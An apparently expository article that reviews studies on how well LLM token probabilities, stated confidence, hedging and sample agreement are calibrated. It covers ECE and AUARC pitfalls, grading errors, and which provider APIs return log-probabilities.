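Plaut and colleagues expected token probabilities to keep getting better at ranking right answers above wrong ones as models became more capable. Later tests support this only under certain conditions. In Kim and Kang's test, token probabilities ranked free-text answers well only when they were computed after the prompt that had produced the answers. In most of the reasoning models that Ozaki and colleagues tested, token probabilities hardly ranked answers at all when they were computed after written reasoning. Switching to p(True) doesn't necessarily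 help, since agreement between samples ranked answers far better than p(True) did in the SimpleQA test in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*.

### Eighty models and three scores

Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, compared three uncertainty scores on MMLU-Pro exam questions. They tested 80 models, from 0.6 to 671 billion parameters, most of them released in 2024 and 2025. Each model wrote a short explanation, an answer letter and a confidence from 0 to 100, and the prompt asked it to hedge if it was unsure. The token score was the geometric mean of the token probabilities over the whole response, and the stated score was the confidence the model wrote. For the hedging score, Llama 4 Maverick read the response with the stated confidence removed and rated how certain it sounded.

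The results for the Qwen3 family support Plaut and colleagues. Tao and colleagues tested six sizes both as base models and after post-training, with reasoning switched off. After post-training, the token score's ECE was higher at all six sizes and its AUROC was higher at five. For the model with 4 billion parameters, for example, ECE rose from 0.324 to 0.418 and AUROC from 0.573 to 0.654. Tao and colleagues write that post-training improved both measures for all three scores, but in their full results the ECE of the token score got worse.

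Averaged over the models, hedging had the lowest ECE and the highest AUROC. Individual models often departed from this average, as the table shows.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE, token | ECE, stated | ECE, hedging | AUROC, token | AUROC, stated | AUROC, hedging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.791 | 0.074 | 0.176 | 0.166 | 0.684 | 0.748 | 0.748 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.601 | 0.240 | 0.286 | 0.274 | 0.676 | 0.740 | 0.759 |
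| Llama-3.1-405B | 0.722 | 0.153 | 0.165 | 0.183 | 0.615 | 0.712 | 0.729 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.697 | 0.149 | 0.228 | 0.218 | 0.688 | 0.689 | 0.705 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning on | 0.841 | 0.042 | 0.099 | 0.092 | 0.791 | 0.733 | 0.726 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.248 | 0.579 | 0.663 | 0.356 | 0.570 | 0.526 | 0.763 |

For all five OpenAI GPT models in the study, the token score had both the lowest ECE and the lowest AUROC of the three scores. The models' accuracy ranged from 60% to 79%, but accuracy plus ECE stayed between 0.84 and 0.89, so the token score seems to have a typical level, as in the tests on maths word problems. If so, GPT-4.1 looks well calibrated mainly because its accuracy happens to be close to that level.

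The high average for hedging is partly an artifact. Small models often ignored the instructions, and Llama 4 Maverick tended to rate such responses as uncertain. Many of these responses were also wrong, so the hedging score ranked Qwen3-0.6B's answers well without measuring doubt the model had expressed. The averages also cover different sets of models, because Claude, DeepSeek and OpenAI's reasoning models provided no usable token probabilities. Several of these models were among the best calibrated on the other two scores.

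Agreement between samples often did better than all three scores, but it required ten extra responses. For Qwen3-32B with reasoning off, agreement had an ECE of 0.082 and an AUROC of 0.817.

### Token probabilities and stated confidence on the same questions

A smaller audit found that token probabilities were much better calibrated than stated confidence. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) tested five open instruction-tuned models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on 500 questions from each of five datasets, in five wordings. They took the probability of the predicted letter, renormalised over the valid letters, and then asked the model for its confidence in a follow-up message. On MMLU-Pro, where the models were right 16% to 29% of the time, the ECE of the token probabilities ranged from 0.085 for Llama-3.2-3B to 0.497 for Gemma-3-4B, while the ECE of stated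 confidence ranged from 0.608 to 0.783.

On the four easier datasets, the difference was usually small or favoured stated confidence. Token probabilities may have done better on the hard test only because they were lower. The audit did not measure discrimination, so it doesn't show which score would be better for rejecting answers.

Kim and Kang's results show that such comparisons are fragile. When they changed only the text before the answer, which of the two scores was better changed in 8 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset by ECE, and in 8 by AUROC, counting only statistically clear changes. Most of the effect came from the instruction, and just asking for a short answer produced much of it.

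Some evidence also suggests that the two scores draw on different information. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), a Gemma model's internal activations at the line break after its answer explained a further 38% of the variance in its stated confidence, beyond what summaries of the answer's token probabilities explained. A model's stated confidence therefore reflects more than its token probabilities, although the result doesn't show that the extra information is accurate.

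### Bins, ties and interpolation

ECE is above zero even for a perfectly calibrated score, because the accuracy in each bin varies by chance. With answers spread evenly over ten bins, the expected ECE of such a score is about 0.10 for 100 answers, 0.045 for 500 and 0.01 for 10,000. Small differences between models on a short test may therefore be due to chance. Bins of equal width are also a problem when a model is nearly always confident, because most answers fall into the top bin. Plaut and colleagues avoided this by putting the same number of answers in each bin. Tao and colleagues repeated their analysis with bins adapted to the scores and got similar results.

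Stated confidence causes a different problem because models use so few numbers. In the Amazon study *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé asked Qwen3-32B to classify film reviews. The model stated only eight different confidence values, and it gave 95% for more than half of the reviews. Rejecting the least certain 23.6% of the answers gave 97.9% accuracy on the rest. To reach 98%, a user had to reject 39.7%, because there was no threshold in between.

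Ties also distort the area under the accuracy-rejection curve (AUARC), a common summary of such results. The curve plots the accuracy of the remaining answers against the share rejected, so the area is the average accuracy over all rejection rates. Suppose a model is 60% accurate and gives every answer the same score. The curve then has only two points, 0.6 with nothing rejected and, by convention, 1 with everything rejected. Joining them with a straight line gives an area of 0.8, even though the score can't distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. Drawing the curve as a step that stays at 0.6 until the end gives an area of 0.6, the same as rejecting answers at random.

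Merdjanovska and colleagues computed both versions for Qwen3-32B, averaged over four classification datasets.

| Score | AUARC, straight lines | AUARC, steps |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among four samples | 0.808 | 0.683 |
| Stated confidence | 0.758 | 0.713 |
| Stated confidence, two best guesses requested | 0.757 | 0.731 |
| Stated confidence, mean of four samples | 0.741 | 0.734 |
| Token probability of the label | 0.723 | 0.723 |

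Agreement among samples fell from first place to last. Random scores had an AUARC of 0.652, so most of agreement's apparent lead came from the straight lines. The token probability has hardly any ties, so its AUARC didn't change.

Merdjanovska and colleagues call the step version correct, but it slightly understates accuracy if software may choose at random among tied answers. Suppose half of the answers have a low score and are 40% accurate, and the other half have a high score and are 80% accurate. Rejecting half of the low-scoring answers at random leaves an accuracy of 67%, while the step version gives 60% and the straight line gives 70%. The straight line is much less accurate once all the low-scoring answers are rejected, because it climbs from 80% to 100% even though the remaining answers all have the same score.

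They also propose breaking the ties by replacing each digit of the stated number with its average under the model's token probabilities. If the tens digit is 9 with probability 0.8 and 8 with probability 0.2, and the units digit is 5 with probability 0.9 and 0 with probability 0.1, a stated 95 becomes 92.5. This raised the step version of AUARC from 0.713 to 0.736, and on the film reviews a user could reach 98% accuracy by rejecting 28.1% of the answers. AUROC rose only from 0.661 to 0.670 and ECE hardly changed, so the main benefit was a finer choice of thresholds.

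### Grading errors and answer length

A calibrated model looks over-confident when a grading program marks correct answers as wrong. Karmakar and Chatterjee found an extreme case on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions. Their program read the first character of each reply, which failed when the prompt asked for reasoning first, because replies then began with words such as "The". Measured accuracy then averaged 14%, compared with 80% under the other prompts. Searching the same replies for phrases such as "Final answer" raised it to 76%, and making the model add a single letter at the end raised it to 81%. A calibrated score averaging 0.80 would have appeared over-confident by about 0.65 under the faulty grading.

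The rule for matching free-text answers to reference answers can also favour one score over another. Kim and Kang counted an answer as correct if it contained a reference answer or was contained in one. Requiring an exact match lowered accuracy by 0.106 on average. When the prompt was the bare question, this shifted the difference in ECE between stated confidence and token probabilities by 0.181 in favour of token probabilities. Token probabilities had mostly been below accuracy and stated confidence above it, so the drop in accuracy brought it closer to the token probabilities and further from stated confidence.

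Grading mistakes can also raise or lower the AUROC of a score that depends on answer length. Suppose 100 answers are all correct, half of them single words and half full sentences, and an exact-match rule marks the sentences wrong. Joint probability is usually lower for longer answers, so its AUROC could be close to 1 even though there are no errors to find. A rule that accepts any answer containing the reference could instead lower the AUROC, by accepting long answers that mention several candidates.

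Evaluators also drop replies that their programs can't parse. Tao and colleagues excluded 17% of responses on average, and up to 5,000 of about 12,000 for Qwen3-0.6B. In the audit, Mistral-7B gave a readable confidence for only 0.2% of the film reviews under one wording of the prompt. The replies that are kept may not be typical, since those that ignore the format are often wrong as well.

Two papers can report different quantities as token ECE. Karmakar and Chatterjee computed it both from the raw probability of the predicted letter and after renormalising over the valid letters. The two versions differed by 0.149 on average over 125 combinations of model, dataset and prompt. In one combination, which used Mistral-7B, the raw version was 0.891 and the renormalised version was 0.066.

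### Which interfaces return token probabilities

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read its full probability distribution over tokens, but users of commercial models see only what the provider's interface returns. Merdjanovska and colleagues list OpenAI, Claude and Amazon's Bedrock among the services that return no log-probabilities, though this is true of only some OpenAI models. OpenAI's interface accepts requests for the log-probabilities of up to 20 candidate tokens per position, and a user in the forum thread *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?* confirmed that such a request works with GPT-4.1-nano, a 2025 model.

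OpenAI's newer models are more restrictive. The reference page *Create chat completion* warns that supported settings differ between models, particularly newer reasoning models. A post in another forum thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, says that requests for logprobs from the GPT-5 series, including GPT-5.3 Chat, are expected to return the error "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models". Forum posts are weak evidence and providers change their interfaces often, so developers should test the exact model they plan to use.

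Access to token probabilities can also depend on the interface used. In the Google forum thread *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*, the user Jiri_Podivin reported an error when requesting log-probabilities from Gemini 2.0 Flash through the OpenAI-compatible interface. Tao and colleagues did obtain token probabilities for that model, so they must have used another route.

A list of 20 candidates is enough for the maximum probability and the margin, but not for entropy. Let $p_1 \ge \dots \ge p_k$ be the listed probabilities, $r$ the probability left over, and $K$ the size of the vocabulary. No missing token can be more probable than $p_k$, and the entropy of the missing part is greatest when all missing tokens are equally likely, so

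$$-\sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i \ln p_i - r\ln p_k \;\le\; H \;\le\; -\sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i \ln p_i + r\ln\frac{K-k}{r}$$

Suppose the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, the top token has a probability of 0.60, and the other 19 listed tokens have 0.01 each. The unlisted tokens share the remaining 0.21, so the true entropy is between 2.15 and 3.93 nats, but the renormalised list has an entropy of only 1.26. If the top token instead has 0.98 and the other 19 have 0.001 each, the true entropy is between 0.16 and 0.17 nats, and the renormalised list gives 0.15. Truncation therefore makes uncertain positions look more certain than they are, but hardly changes the estimated entropy of confident ones.

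A short list can also omit some of the answer letters. With 200 candidates per position, Karmakar and Chatterjee found all ten letters for only 79% of the MMLU-Pro questions. The missing letters had very little probability, so omitting them barely affected the renormalised confidence. With 20 candidates, letters will be missing more often, but a missing letter can't be more probable than the least probable token on the list.
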